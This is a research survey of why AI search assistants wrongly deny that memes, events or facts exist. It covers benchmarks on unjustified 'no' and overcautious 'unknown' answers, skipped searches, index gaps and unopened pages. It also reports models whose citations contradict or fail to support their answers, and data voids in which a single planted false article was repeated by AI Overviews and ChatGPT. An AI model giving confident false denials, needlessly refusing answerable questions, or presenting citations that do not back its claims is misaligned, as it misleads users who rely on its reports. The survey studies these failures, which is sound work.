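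Even with the certificate, Haiku recognised the third version as insufficient only 12% of the time and Gemma only 2%, compared with 92% for Qwen. Haiku and Gemma were both almost perfect on the second version. When the prompt stated the rule without asking for reasoning or a certificate, Qwen answered "unknown" to every proceedings question, including all those that deserved a "no". Its over-closure rate was therefore perfect, and a developer who checked only that rate would have missed these errors.

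The drug labels were easier. In one question, the models had to decide whether the warnings section of the label for atropine contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The three versions of the text are the full section, a single subsection on blood pressure, and the "Highlights" page, which carries a notice that it does not include all the information needed to use the drug. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, the models correctly answered "unknown" for the Highlights pages 85% to 100% of the time. As in the invented examples, they did much better when the text included a notice that it was incomplete.

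Larger and newer models may do better on all of this, so these rates are not estimates for today's leading assistants.

### Refusing to say "no" when the source is complete

*ClosureBench* found the opposite error in other models. In one example, a software service needs deployment approval, and the records do not mention any. The prompt states whether the approval records are complete. If they are, the service has no approval and the model should answer "false"; otherwise, it should answer "unknown".

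In the hardest questions, only some kinds of record were declared complete. When the missing fact belonged to a complete record, the correct answer was "false", but five of the six models gave it between 5% and 62% of the time. Their usual mistake was to answer "unknown". The sixth, Llama 4 Maverick, was almost always right, so the questions were answerable. When the missing fact belonged to an incomplete record, four models correctly answered "unknown" every time.

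The two benchmarks used different models and kinds of prompt, so it is hard to say why one found mostly over-closure and the other mostly under-closure. *ClosureBench* states the rules in formal language and declares in the prompt which records are complete, whereas CROWN-QA often leaves the model to infer completeness from ordinary words. Since models made both kinds of error, making them more cautious would not be enough.

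Excessive caution causes practical problems. When *ClosureBench* replaced its true-or-false questions with decisions, the same five models asked for more information in 21% to 46% of the cases in which they should have refused a request. Another version gave the models one complete source and one partial source. DeepSeek V4 Flash treated a gap in the partial source as proof of absence about 30% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro never did this, but in 14% of cases it failed to draw the justified "no" from the complete source. An assistant that combines web results with an official register could make either mistake.

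### Did the system look in the right place?

A complete source doesn't help if the system never opens it. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) presents a way to test this for AI agents that search a company's files. The questions in its "Silence" track check whether an agent looked in the right places before stating that something did not happen.

Flynt's program scans the event log of a simulated company for events that should lead to others. For example, a serious customer complaint should lead to a written review called a postmortem. If the log has no postmortem, the program records which files an agent would have to check before denying that one exists. Other questions concern reviews and pages that do exist, so an agent can't succeed by always answering "no". The answer counts for 30% of the score and the search for 70%. The program scores the search using a record of the agent's searches and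 the files it opened, not the agent's own account.

One question was whether a page involving an employee called Jamie had been created on a certain day. The page existed, but the agent, which used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, replied that it did not and named a different page by someone else. The agent had never opened the page that would have proved it wrong. It scored 0 for the answer and 0.273 for the search, or 0.191 overall. Flynt then gave two other models the question and the agent's reply and asked them to grade the reply. Kimi-K2.6 gave it 0.9 and praised the agent for checking all the activity on that date, and ChatGPT-5.5 gave it 0.85.

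The comparison is harsh on the two graders, because they had neither the correct answer nor the search record. But users of AI search are often in the same position, since they seldom see a full search record.

Across the track's 39 questions, the agent's average answer score was 0.359 with search tools and 0.487 without access to the files. Flynt describes the second figure as close to chance. Searching appears to have made the answers worse, perhaps because the agent took shallow searches that found nothing as proof that nothing existed. But the difference amounts to only about five questions and comes from one model in one simulated company, so it may be an accident.

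GroundEval also needs a list of the places to check. A company can write one for its own files, but no list could cover every place where a meme might appear. On the open web, an assistant can at least say that it found nothing in the sources it checked, rather than that nothing exists. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), which describes a method for checking the work of AI agents, requires the scope of any claim of absence to match the source checked.

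### When a confident "no" is justified

An assistant that follows these rules can still justify a "no" in several ways, even if no web index is complete. If it relied only on gaps in general web results and demanded complete coverage every time, it would have to answer "unknown" to every question about whether something exists, which would be useless.

For a narrower question, an assistant can use a complete source, such as the conference indexes and drug labels in CROWN-QA. The source must also cover the right period, since last year's complete list can't rule out a paper from this year.

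An assistant can also answer "no" because it found evidence that contradicts the claim, and then how much it searched matters much less. *LLMpedia*'s prompt gives the example of a claim that something was founded in 1850 when the evidence gives 1920. If the person who invented a fake meme admits it in a reliable interview, an assistant can deny that the meme was real without searching every forum.

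The third case is an event so prominent that a search would almost certainly find it. In an Illinois Times column, the philosopher Sandy Goldberg gives the example of the Eiffel Tower collapsing. Someone who has heard nothing about it can safely assume that the tower is still standing. Goldberg contrasts this with a friend who denied that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply, because he thought he would have heard about it. Poverty had in fact fallen sharply, but this had received little coverage, so the friend made the human equivalent of an over-closure error.

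Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, list five conditions that Goldberg sets for this kind of reasoning. A source must exist, cover the subject reliably, have had enough time to report the event, and not have reported it, and the person must be in a position to receive any report. For an AI search system, the last condition means that the right page must reach the model and the model must use it. A week-old meme may fail the time condition, and an obscure forum joke may fail the coverage condition.

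Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence can be when the conditions hold. Suppose a rumour makes it 10% likely that the tower has collapsed. If it had, a search index would have a 99.9% chance of containing a report by the next day, and one query would have a 95% chance of finding that report. A single failed query then reduces the probability of a collapse to about 0.6%, and a second independent failure reduces it to about 0.04%. These numbers are also invented, but they would have to be badly wrong to make "no" an unreasonable answer.

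CROWN-QA's rule would still require "unknown" here, because a web index is not a complete list of events. That rule suits a drug label or a legal exclusion list, where a reader may take "no" as a guarantee. It is too strict for everyday questions, where an assistant should be able to deny something when its coverage makes an error very unlikely.

The search for Trolley Heron falls far short of that standard. In the example with the incomplete index, the meme still has a 76% chance of being real after three failed queries. The best reply would be that the search did not find the meme, but it may well exist, since it could be too new or obscure for the index.

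## Why does the search miss content that is online?

Online content may fail to reach the model because the system doesn't search, the index lacks the page, the query doesn't match it, or other pages rank above it. Outsiders can often see whether an assistant searched, but they can't inspect its index, so a failure to search is the easiest of these problems to measure.

### The system does not search

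The false denial of Nicolás Maduro's capture started a dispute about why such errors happen. According to CJR, *Wired* called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because a model has no information from after its training cutoff. The version of ChatGPT that *Wired* used had a cutoff of September 2024, sixteen months before the raid.

Researchers at the Tow Center, writing in CJR, reject this explanation. They argue that if the cutoff were the limit, ChatGPT would give an outdated answer every time. But when they asked the same question on 5 January, two days after the raid, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers conclude that ChatGPT is inconsistent about when it searches.

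The retest shows that the cutoff alone can't explain the denial, since a search can get around it. It is weaker evidence of inconsistent decisions about whether to search, because OpenAI may have changed the software that triggers searches during those two days without changing the model. It would have been better to ask the question many times within an hour and record which replies involved a search.

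Perplexity said its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which suggests a different fault. CJR interprets this to mean that something in the wording or context led the system to use less computing power on the question, so the answer may have come from old data. A system that uses less computing power on implausible questions would do worst on unexpected events, such as the overnight capture of a head of state.

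*Wired* and CJR also disagree about who is responsible. *Wired* urges readers to remember that AI platforms are "likely to be stuck in the past". CJR objects that users would have to anticipate a decision they can neither see nor control. Perplexity promises content "sourced from the Web in real time", and CJR argues that failing to search on a straightforward question about current events is "a product defect".

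CJR has the stronger case. *Wired*'s warning is true of a model without web search, but companies advertise search as the way around that limit. A reply that begins "That didn't happen" also gives the user no hint that it may be based on old data. OpenAI promises less than Perplexity, however, since it says in its marketing only that ChatGPT "will choose to search" depending on the question.

Systems also skip necessary searches on routine questions. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025; latest results August 2026) measured how often they do this, using 288 questions about facts that changed after the models' training cutoffs, such as who currently runs a company. The models therefore could not answer correctly from memory. They could search up to twice, but the prompt did not encourage them to.

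| Model | Searched | Correct overall | Share of errors made without searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5% | 68.4% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0% | 60.8% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 71.4% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.9% | 66.2% | 18% |

Every answer without a search was wrong, and the last column follows from that. All four models made most of their errors after searching, though skipped searches caused a large minority. Kale also wrote a simple program that always searched Google and gave the model a summary of the top two results. With it, the same models got 85% to 91% right, so the answers were not hard to find. The program used a different search engine from the models' own tools, so the improvement did not come only from searching every time.

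Kale's questions are about the present, which is a clue that a search is needed. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, compared questions with and without such clues. They used a model to write 200 multiple-choice questions from news published on 17 and 18 November 2025. Of these, 117 contained a clue, such as a year or the word "recent", and 83 did not. GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of the questions with a clue and 82% of those without one. The rates were 99% and 77% for Grok 4 Fast, and 34% and 2% for Mistral Small.

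When Mistral Small searched, it answered 38 of 39 questions correctly. On 90 others, it chose "not enough information" without searching, although a search would probably have found many of the answers.

The study is preliminary. The test program told Grok and Mistral to search only for current information or obscure facts, but a bug kept it from giving GPT-5 mini the same instruction. The instruction may have made Mistral search too rarely, although Grok searched often despite it. The questions with clues may also differ from the others in more than their wording. Still, all three models searched less when a question had no clue, and "What is the Trolley Heron meme?" has none.

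### The index lacks the page

A system that always searches can still find only what its index contains. Crawlers take time to discover a new page. The delay varies, and Google's can be short. In *The AI Slop Loop*, the search consultant Ray describes publishing an article on a personal blog in January 2026 and seeing its contents in an AI Overview within 24 hours. A BBC journalist's article appeared just as fast, even though its site had very few visitors from search.

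One search engine may not yet have indexed a page that another already has. In *Confirmed*, Solis asked ChatGPT about a new page that Bing had not indexed. ChatGPT's reply included text that matched Google's snippet for the page, so it apparently got the text through Google. An assistant that relied only on Bing would have missed the page.

Some pages never enter an index. A site owner can use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers which pages to avoid, with different rules for each company's crawler. According to *AI Platforms & Models*, a guide from the marketing company Goodie, blocking OpenAI's crawler keeps a site's pages out of ChatGPT's search results. The block may be incomplete if ChatGPT can also get extracts through Google, as Solis found.

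The companies disclose little about which indexes they use, so much of the information comes from firms that help businesses appear in AI answers. Peec's *Where ChatGPT search results come from* reports that ChatGPT combines OpenAI's own index with results from at least eight outside providers. Peec identified these providers partly from labels in the data ChatGPT's servers send.

Peec's chief product officer, Malte Landwehr, also ran a test in which he picked a website with no visitors from search and asked only ChatGPT about it, on particular days. Google's statistics for the site spiked on those days, which suggests that ChatGPT was sending queries to Google.

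Huang reports in *The Startup Powering Perplexity, Meta's AI Search* that Brave, best known for its web browser, sells several AI companies access to its search index. Huang wrote this when Perplexity was nearing a $9 billion valuation, so the arrangements may have changed.

| Assistant | Reported sources of web results |
|---|---|
| Gemini and Google's AI Overviews | Google's index |
| Copilot | Microsoft's Bing |
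| ChatGPT | OpenAI's index and at least eight outside providers, including Google, Bing, Yelp and Tripadvisor |
| Claude | Brave Search, which Anthropic has not confirmed |
| Perplexity | Its own crawler, Brave's index and Google results bought from the company SerpApi |
| Meta AI | Its own crawler and Brave's index |
| Grok | Its own crawler and live posts from X |

AI search systems could lose some of these sources. SerpApi sends Google automated searches disguised as searches by ordinary users and sells the results to Perplexity and others, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). Google sued to stop this, but in July 2026 a federal judge permanently dismissed the claim over ordinary search results, which the ruling treated as public facts (Stan, *Court tosses Google's DMCA suit against scraper SerpApi*, 2026). The judge dismissed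 the rest of the case in November. If Google had won, Perplexity could have lost a source of results.

OpenAI is also far from being able to answer every query from its own index. Peec's *ChatGPT built its own search index* reports that, according to OpenAI's Nick Turley, the company would need at least five years just to determine whether this was achievable, even with full access to Google's index data.

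### Content behind logins, in pictures and in deleted posts

Memes and forum threads often appear on platforms that control who can read them. Reddit holds more than 27 billion posts and comments, and *Reddit, AI, and the Era of Data Silos* (ykevinzhang, 2026) describes it as one of the last major social networks that people can read without logging in. But on 29 October 2026 Reddit announced that it would become a mainly logged-in service, partly to stop bots from copying its content (Fischer, 2026, *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*).

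The change will not necessarily remove Reddit threads from search engines. People who follow a search result or shared link will still see that page, and Reddit is still deciding what else to show visitors who are not logged in. Google and OpenAI made deals with Reddit in 2024 to use its content, while Reddit has sued Anthropic. An old thread may therefore remain available to Gemini and ChatGPT but become harder to reach for an assistant whose developer has no licence.

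Grok can draw on live X posts, while other assistants may have to wait until an article quotes one. But this access doesn't always prevent errors. Grok was replying on X when it dismissed the video of Charlie Kirk's shooting as a "meme edit".

Most Discord conversations never appear as public web pages that a crawler could read, because they take place in groups that people join with an account. A joke that began in such a group may be familiar to thousands of people before any search engine can find it. TikTok videos can be public, but the joke may be in the speech or the pictures, and an index that stores only the written description and hashtags would not contain it.

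The same problem affects memes that are still images. People usually write the caption into the picture, so thousands of versions of Trolley Heron could be online without the words "Trolley Heron" appearing as text on any page. Software can read words in images, but the search tool can find those captions only if someone has run that software and added the results to the index.

Search can also miss a meme's origin because the original post was deleted. If the person who photographed the heron deletes the post before a crawler reaches it, the crawler will not find the page that would explain where the meme came from, even though copies of the picture continue to spread.

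### The query does not match the page

Suppose the index does contain a good explanation of Trolley Heron, in a forum thread called "Where did the shopping cart bird come from?" A user in Britain asks about Trolley Heron, and the model searches for "Trolley Heron meme". Neither "trolley" nor "heron" appears in the thread, because the people posting there are American and don't know what kind of bird it is.

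Many search tools also match pages by meaning, so they may connect "trolley" with "shopping cart" and "heron" with "bird". The thread may then appear, but so may news reports about real birds that wandered into supermarkets. Adding "supermarket photo" to the query favours the news reports even more. If the model searches for the exact phrase "Trolley Heron", it excludes every page that uses another name.

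Searching for "shopping cart bird" would find the thread immediately. But the model can't learn this name until it finds a page that mentions both names, and such a page may not exist in the first week. By then, people may also be calling the bird Gerald, which is useless as a search term because so many other pages contain it.

The PC Gamer writer's search for an old forum's slogan failed in a similar way, because "Fool's Gold" has a well-known meaning unrelated to the forum.

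Kale's study gives some idea of how often queries fail. Two annotators examined a sample of wrong answers that the models had given after searching, and assigned each to one of three causes:

- a poor query, for example one that left out an important name or condition
- poor sources, meaning that the query was good but the results were outdated, unreliable or insufficient
- poor use of evidence, meaning that the model had the right information but its answer did not reflect it

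On the questions about recent changes, poor queries caused 39% to 45% of the errors by GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Poor sources caused 40% to 48%, and poor use of evidence caused only 11% to 16%. The published figures for GPT-5 add up to 107%, so at least one must be wrong.

When the first search failed, a second often failed too. Sonnet answered 76% of questions correctly when it searched once, but only 27% when it searched twice. For GPT-5 mini, the figures were 84% and 68%. Models tend to search again when the first attempt has failed, so the second search did not necessarily do harm. But rewording the query did not reliably help, even for questions about well-documented facts with established names. Memes with several competing names are probably harder to search for.

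### Other pages rank higher, or no good page exists

A well-worded query can still fail if the right page ranks too low. If a search tool returns ten results, a page in fortieth place does not reach the model. New and obscure pages are at a disadvantage because older pages have had more time to attract links and visitors. When a company changes its chief executive, for example, years of pages naming the previous one can outrank the announcement.

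Some topics have no good page to rank, and unreliable pages can dominate the results in these data voids. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a paper in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, tested whether data voids explain why chatbots sometimes cite the Pravda network, a group of websites linked to the Kremlin. NewsGuard had reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers, and suggested that the network was flooding the web with propaganda to influence AI systems.

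In April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions based on Russian disinformation to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They repeated each question from Britain and Switzerland and collected 416 replies. Only 21 replies (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Of those 34, 14 answered NewsGuard's very specific questions. The other 20 answered questions that the researchers had written to match details found only in Pravda stories, for example about biological laboratories in Armenia. The chatbots seldom cited Pravda sites on subjects that reputable media had covered.

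This result supports the view that chatbots cite bad sources when good ones are scarce, but it does not rule out manipulation, since a propaganda network can deliberately publish on subjects that nobody else covers. The test also made this result more likely, because the researchers wrote some questions to match pages that only the Pravda network had. The study is small and the models are now old, so the 5% figure is not a good guide to current systems.

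Ray's experiment shows that a single false article can fill a data void. The blog article that reached Google's AI Overviews within 24 hours described a January 2026 update to Google's ranking system that never happened, and said that Google "approved the update between slices of leftover pizza". Ray's site was the only source, but the AI Overview presented the update as real. When Ray asked about the pizza, the overview repeated the detail and connected it to real problems Google had with pizza-related searches in 2024. ChatGPT also repeated the story, but with a note that it did not match Google's official communications.

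Ray wondered whether the site's good reputation among search specialists had helped. The BBC journalist's article suggests that a reputation is unnecessary. It ranked technology journalists by how well they eat hot dogs, with its author first. Although the article was on a site with little traffic, Google's Gemini app, AI Overviews and ChatGPT all repeated the ranking, while Claude did not. Google again pointed to data voids in its reply.

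Neither experiment measures how often this happens, and hardly anyone would search for hot-dog-eating journalists. But Ray first noticed the problem without planting anything. In 2025, Perplexity described a nonexistent Google update, the "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update", citing two marketing agencies' blogs. Ray believes one AI-generated article invented the update and automated sites copied the story until it had enough sources to look established. Months later, according to Ray, assistants still described the update as real.

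When little has been written about a subject, a single unreliable page can determine whether the assistant denies that the subject exists or gives a false account of it. For example, if an automated site has published an invented history of Trolley Heron, the assistant may repeat it, and no other search result will contradict it.

### How many search failures come from missing evidence?

*SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) analyzes 1,243 failed attempts by eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, on five benchmarks that require many searches. With help from another model, annotators read the record of each attempt and identified the earliest decisive mistake.

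| Main cause of failure | Share | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate mismanagement | 27.2% | Found possible answers but compared or updated them badly |
| Search coverage gap | 22.8% | Never looked for or opened the evidence it needed |
| Constraint neglect | 19.1% | Accepted an answer that broke a condition in the question |
| Unverified source reliance | 16.5% | Trusted a source, such as a snippet, without checking it |
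| Entity–relation misbinding | 11.3% | Attached a fact to the wrong person, date or thing |
| Unsupported answer | 3.0% | Answered without evidence, for none of the reasons above |

Coverage gaps accounted for less than a quarter of the failures. In a quarter of failed attempts, the correct answer appeared word for word in the material the model had retrieved. Coverage gaps caused 29% to 33% of failures in the models that made the fewest searches and page visits, and 16% to 19% in those that made the most. The models that searched most failed more often by mishandling candidates or ignoring conditions.

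The 22.8% figure understates how often content fails to reach a model, because Liang and colleagues counted only gaps that a better search could have avoided. They discarded cases in which the search engine never returned anything or every relevant page was unreachable, so a meme missing from the index would not be counted. They discarded 431 of their initial 1,674 failures, for this and four other reasons. Even if all 431 had been retrieval gaps, such gaps would make up 43% of the initial failures.

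In Kale's results, by contrast, poor queries and poor sources caused most of the errors, and poor use of evidence caused few. The kind of question probably explains much of this difference. Kale asked simple factual questions and allowed two searches, so a model that found the right page had little more to work out. Liang and colleagues used puzzles with several conditions, in which a model must keep track of many possible answers. A question about whether a meme exists is closer to Kale's, because one good page would usually settle it. For such questions, failing to find the page is likely to be a larger part of the problem than 22.8%.

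## Why do models overlook evidence that the search returned?

Even when a search returns the right page, a model may answer without opening it, or open it and still give an outdated answer. Walters and colleagues studied both problems with 225 facts that changed after the models' training cutoffs. The facts cover football and basketball transfers, company executives, quarterly revenues, deaths, drug labels and chemicals newly classified as carcinogens. Each fact has an old and a current value, so the researchers could distinguish outdated answers from other mistakes.

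They first tested GPT-5.6 Luna with OpenAI's own web search. Luna is the lightest of the three GPT-5.6 models, but many people use it. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in August that Luna would become the default for ChatGPT's Free and Go users.

The researchers then gave Luna and five open-weight models the same ten saved search results for each fact. They ran one of the five both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of six open-weight configurations. The results always included a page with the correct answer, so a gap in the index can't explain the errors in this part of the study.

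### A wrong answer about PayPal

In one test, the prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026 and asked Luna whether the statement "Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal" was accurate. Luna searched once, received 18 results and opened none. It replied that the statement was accurate and cited an old article on PayPal's website. But Enrique Lores had been chief executive since 1 March, a change PayPal (2026) had announced on 3 February.

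Luna's query contained Chriss's name and the word "CEO", and it restricted the search to PayPal's main website. Such a query is more likely to find pages that support the claim than pages that name a successor. PayPal publishes its press releases on a separate site, so the restriction would have excluded the announcement. The published record gives the number of results but not their text, so none of the 18 may have mentioned Lores. The bad query may therefore have contributed to the mistake as much as the failure to open the pages did.

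### Answering from snippets

In the test with OpenAI's search, Luna searched every time it could but opened no page in 53.6% of episodes (an episode is one run of one prompt). With the ten saved results, it opened no page in only 9.9% of episodes, so whether Luna opens pages depends heavily on the search tool. OpenAI's tool returned an average of 23 results per search, which may have given Luna more text to answer from.

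Every row of the table except the first gives results with saved pages. The accuracy column covers only plain questions, such as "Which club does Bernardo Silva play for?", and excludes abstentions. The other column covers all types of prompt.

| Model | Accuracy on plain questions | Episodes with no page opened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's search | 93.5% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 91.8% | 9.9% |
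| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.4% | 13.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 2.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.4% | 7.9% |
| gemma-4-31b | 92.0% | 64.6% |
| gemma-4-31b with reasoning | 89.6% | 56.5% |
| qwen3-8b | 85.8% | 76.0% |

Every model answered at least 85% of the plain questions correctly, so overlooking evidence was the exception. But the test may understate the problem in ordinary chats, because most prompts required a final line in a fixed format that allowed the reply "cannot verify". In a separate check without search, adding this line reduced Luna's rate of agreeing with false claims by 17.5 percentage points.

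Across all the models with saved results, snippet-only answers were stale 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. Skipping pages may not have caused the whole difference. The model that skipped pages most often, qwen3-8b, was also the least accurate, so the pooled figures partly compare a weaker model with stronger ones. Gemma-4-31b without reasoning skipped pages far more often than gpt-oss-120b but was about as accurate on plain questions.

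How much a snippet helps also depends on the subject. At least one snippet contained the current value for 90% of the finance facts, compared with 8% of the drug-label facts. Sports was the hardest case because the snippets gave the current club for 72% of players and the old club for 70%, so the models often had to work out which was newer. In the open-weight models, snippet-only answers about sports were stale 20% of the time, compared with 2% when the model cited a page it had opened, although the second figure comes from only 48 answers. The first line of a player's Wikipedia page usually names the current club, so opening that page would have settled most of these questions.

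Other agents also leave useful pages unopened. *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) compared three commercial search services by giving an agent using GPT-5.4 100 hard questions. Brave's snippets contained enough to answer 30 of the questions, but the agent opened a supporting page for only three of those 30. It could still answer from the snippets alone, but for 27 of the 100 questions at least one snippet contradicted the correct answer.

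Moving the right page to the top of the results does not solve the problem either. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, on puzzles from BrowseComp-Plus. This set has 830 difficult puzzles, about 100,000 saved documents, and labels for the documents that support each answer. Although a page containing the answer was placed first in the first list of results, the models opened a page with the decisive evidence in only 36% to 46% of episodes. These percentages are rough because the test used just 25 or 26 puzzles per model.

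### Citations that contradict the answer

Walters and colleagues call a citation unfaithful when the cited page contradicts the answer. For example, an answer might state that a footballer plays for Manchester City but cite a page that gives the player's club as Real Madrid. With the saved results, the share of answers with an unfaithful citation ranged from 1.0% to 9.4% across models.

Unfaithful citations mostly accompanied stale answers. When the researchers asked plain questions and requested sources, 27 of the 33 citations for stale answers were unfaithful, compared with 6 of 694 for current answers. Users could therefore usually discover the mistake by clicking the link, but would miss it if they took the link as proof that the model had checked.

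The PayPal citation is probably faithful in this sense, because the old article presumably describes Chriss as chief executive. A citation can match its page and still support a false answer if the page is out of date.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition, which requires the cited page to support the statement and to have helped produce it. If a model answers from its training data that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cites a retrieved page that agrees, the citation is correct, but the page did not help produce the answer. The paper calls this post-rationalisation and estimates that it affected up to 57% of citations in one experiment. That experiment used a single older model and documents that the researchers had altered, so its figure is not comparable with the 1.0% to 9.4% above.

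In long research reports, the cited page often doesn't contain the claim at all. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked reports by 14 models. Among the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 94% of links worked and over 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. The method may overcount failures because it applies a citation to all the uncited sentences before it in a passage, including some that the model may not have meant it to support.

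More searching made these citations worse. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims that the cited pages supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4, and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant, so the models probably mixed up facts as the amount of text grew.

Amani and colleagues split AI search replies from real and test conversations into single claims, and could not trace at least 15% to 20% of them to any page the search had returned. These claims probably came from the models' memory. They scored lowest for factual accuracy, at 2.84 out of 5 for ChatGPT, compared with 3.47 for claims that the nearest citation supported.

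### Giving the model the page directly

Walters and colleagues tested whether models could use the evidence once they had it. For each of 50 athletes who had changed clubs, they asked three models to check a claim that named the former club. They compared giving the models no evidence, the ten search results, and the athlete's Wikipedia page in the prompt itself. Each cell shows how many times the model wrongly accepted the old club. The totals vary because some replies were empty.

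| Model | No evidence | Search results | Page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| qwen3-8b | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

gemma-4-31b made no errors when the page was in the prompt. It hadn't opened a page in any of its 14 failures with the search results, so its difficulty was reaching the evidence rather than understanding it. Putting the page in the prompt removed only half of qwen3-8b's errors.

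The first column shows that qwen3-8b accepted the old club only once without any evidence, but 16 times when it could search. Stale answers can therefore come from search results as well as from the model's memory, since many snippets still give the old club.

Pagadala and colleagues obtained a similar improvement on their puzzles. Putting the decisive passages in the prompt, rather than unhelpful ones, raised accuracy by 51 percentage points for Qwen3.5 and 22 points for Nemotron. However, in 19 of 51 episodes, Nemotron had the passages from the start but kept searching until it reached its limit and gave no answer.

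They also tested whether an earlier mistake in the conversation makes a model ignore evidence. They gave four models passages containing the answer, with or without a wrong answer that the same model had previously given. Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73% to 57% when the wrong answer appeared as the assistant's own confident statement, and to 40% when a user insisted that the wrong answer was right. The confident statement barely affected the other three models. The user's insistence reduced gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 95% to 82%, but more because the model declined to answer than because it agreed with the user.

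An earlier wrong answer could have contributed to ChatGPT's repeated denials of the iPhone 16 Pro. However, the user was insisting on the truth, and the model may not have searched at all.

Models may also lose track of the question while they read. In a normal search, the question comes before long pages of text, so Walters and colleagues repeated it in full after each page the model opened. They tried this on failed "fact-sheet checks", in which the model must find the one outdated line in a short list of facts about a person or drug. One list about the footballer Bernardo Silva mentions his playing style, French bulldog and marriage before the outdated line, which gives his former club. Repeating the question fixed 41 of 157 failures, or 26%. The rate ranged from 1 of 22 for gemma-4-31b to 4 of 7 for the same model with reasoning.

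These figures probably overstate the benefit. The researchers reran only the failures, and some of them might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. They also didn't check whether repeating the question would turn any correct answers into errors.

### How the old answer wins inside the model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the numbers that represent the text, and the model uses the last layer's numbers to choose the next word. Researchers can use a method called the logit lens to turn the numbers at an earlier layer into a score for each possible next word, as if that layer were the last.

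Walters and colleagues used this method and a related one to compare the scores for two football clubs. One prompt was about Anthony Gordon, who had moved from Newcastle United to Barcelona. It listed things the model supposedly knew about Gordon, including the false statement that he played for Newcastle, and ended with "Anthony Gordon plays for". A second version also contained Gordon's current Wikipedia page, which names Barcelona.

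In a late layer of qwen3-8b, adding the page raised Barcelona's score by 15.59 and lowered Newcastle's by 5.96, and the model answered "Barcelona". With the same prompt, the page also raised Barcelona's score in gpt-oss-20b but did not lower Newcastle's enough, and the model answered "Newcastle United".

The same pattern appeared in other failures. In both of these models, the new club typically ranked above the old one partway through the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the last few. In gemma-4-31b, the old club led throughout. In the failed cases of all three models, the page still raised the new club's score, though by less than in the successful ones, and it did much less to lower the old club's score. So the models had processed the page, but its effect was too weak to change the answer.

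The prompt also included the old club, as a fact that the model supposedly knew. The page therefore conflicted with other text in the prompt as well as with anything the model retained from training, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the model's memory.

The analysis is also correlational, because the researchers read the scores at each layer but did not alter them. The late change may have caused the wrong answer or merely accompanied it, and the cause could lie in an earlier layer that the method reads poorly. Researchers could test this by copying the internal numbers from a successful run into a failed one and checking whether the answer changes.

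Other researchers have altered models directly to change how far they rely on memory or on the text. According to *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026), one team did this by removing some of a model's attention heads, the parts that carry information from one word to another. Another team found a single direction in one layer that could be adjusted to control the same choice. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes work in which heads that favoured memory began to favour the text, and vice versa, after a slight change in how strongly the two conflicted. Adjusting one head may therefore not work reliably.

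### Searching to confirm a guess

In the PayPal example, Luna's query repeated the claim it was supposed to check. *LiveBrowseComp* suggests that agents may often search this way, forming a guess from memory and then looking for pages that confirm it.

The researchers first gave six models the BrowseComp-Plus puzzles without any search tools. They counted a puzzle as solved if at least one of four attempts was correct, and the models solved 26.1% on average. They then let the models search, but removed from the index every document that supported the right answer. All six models did worse than they had without tools, and the average fell to 6.2%. MiniMax M2.5, which had solved the most without tools (44.5%), now solved 8.0%, and Kimi-K2.6 came last with 2.3%.

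The researchers conclude that the models use search mainly to confirm guesses and abandon correct guesses when they find no support. Records of ordinary searches, in which the supporting documents were available, fit this conclusion. More than half of the queries contained key information that first appeared in the model's reasoning rather than in a search result. When a search did return supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

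However, some of the fall from 26.1% to 6.2% may have come from models following instructions not to guess. In the test without tools, the instructions were to make a "best educated guess" when uncertain, while the standard instructions for searching were to "avoid unsupported speculation". Not guessing can be better for users, who can't tell a correct guess from a wrong one when neither has support.

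Irrelevant text alone can also suppress a remembered answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment with six models that could answer a question correctly from memory. When the researchers put an unrelated passage before the question, the models no longer gave that answer in over 60% of cases. The search tool in the blocked test returned only unhelpful documents, which could have had the same effect even if the models were not trying to confirm a guess.

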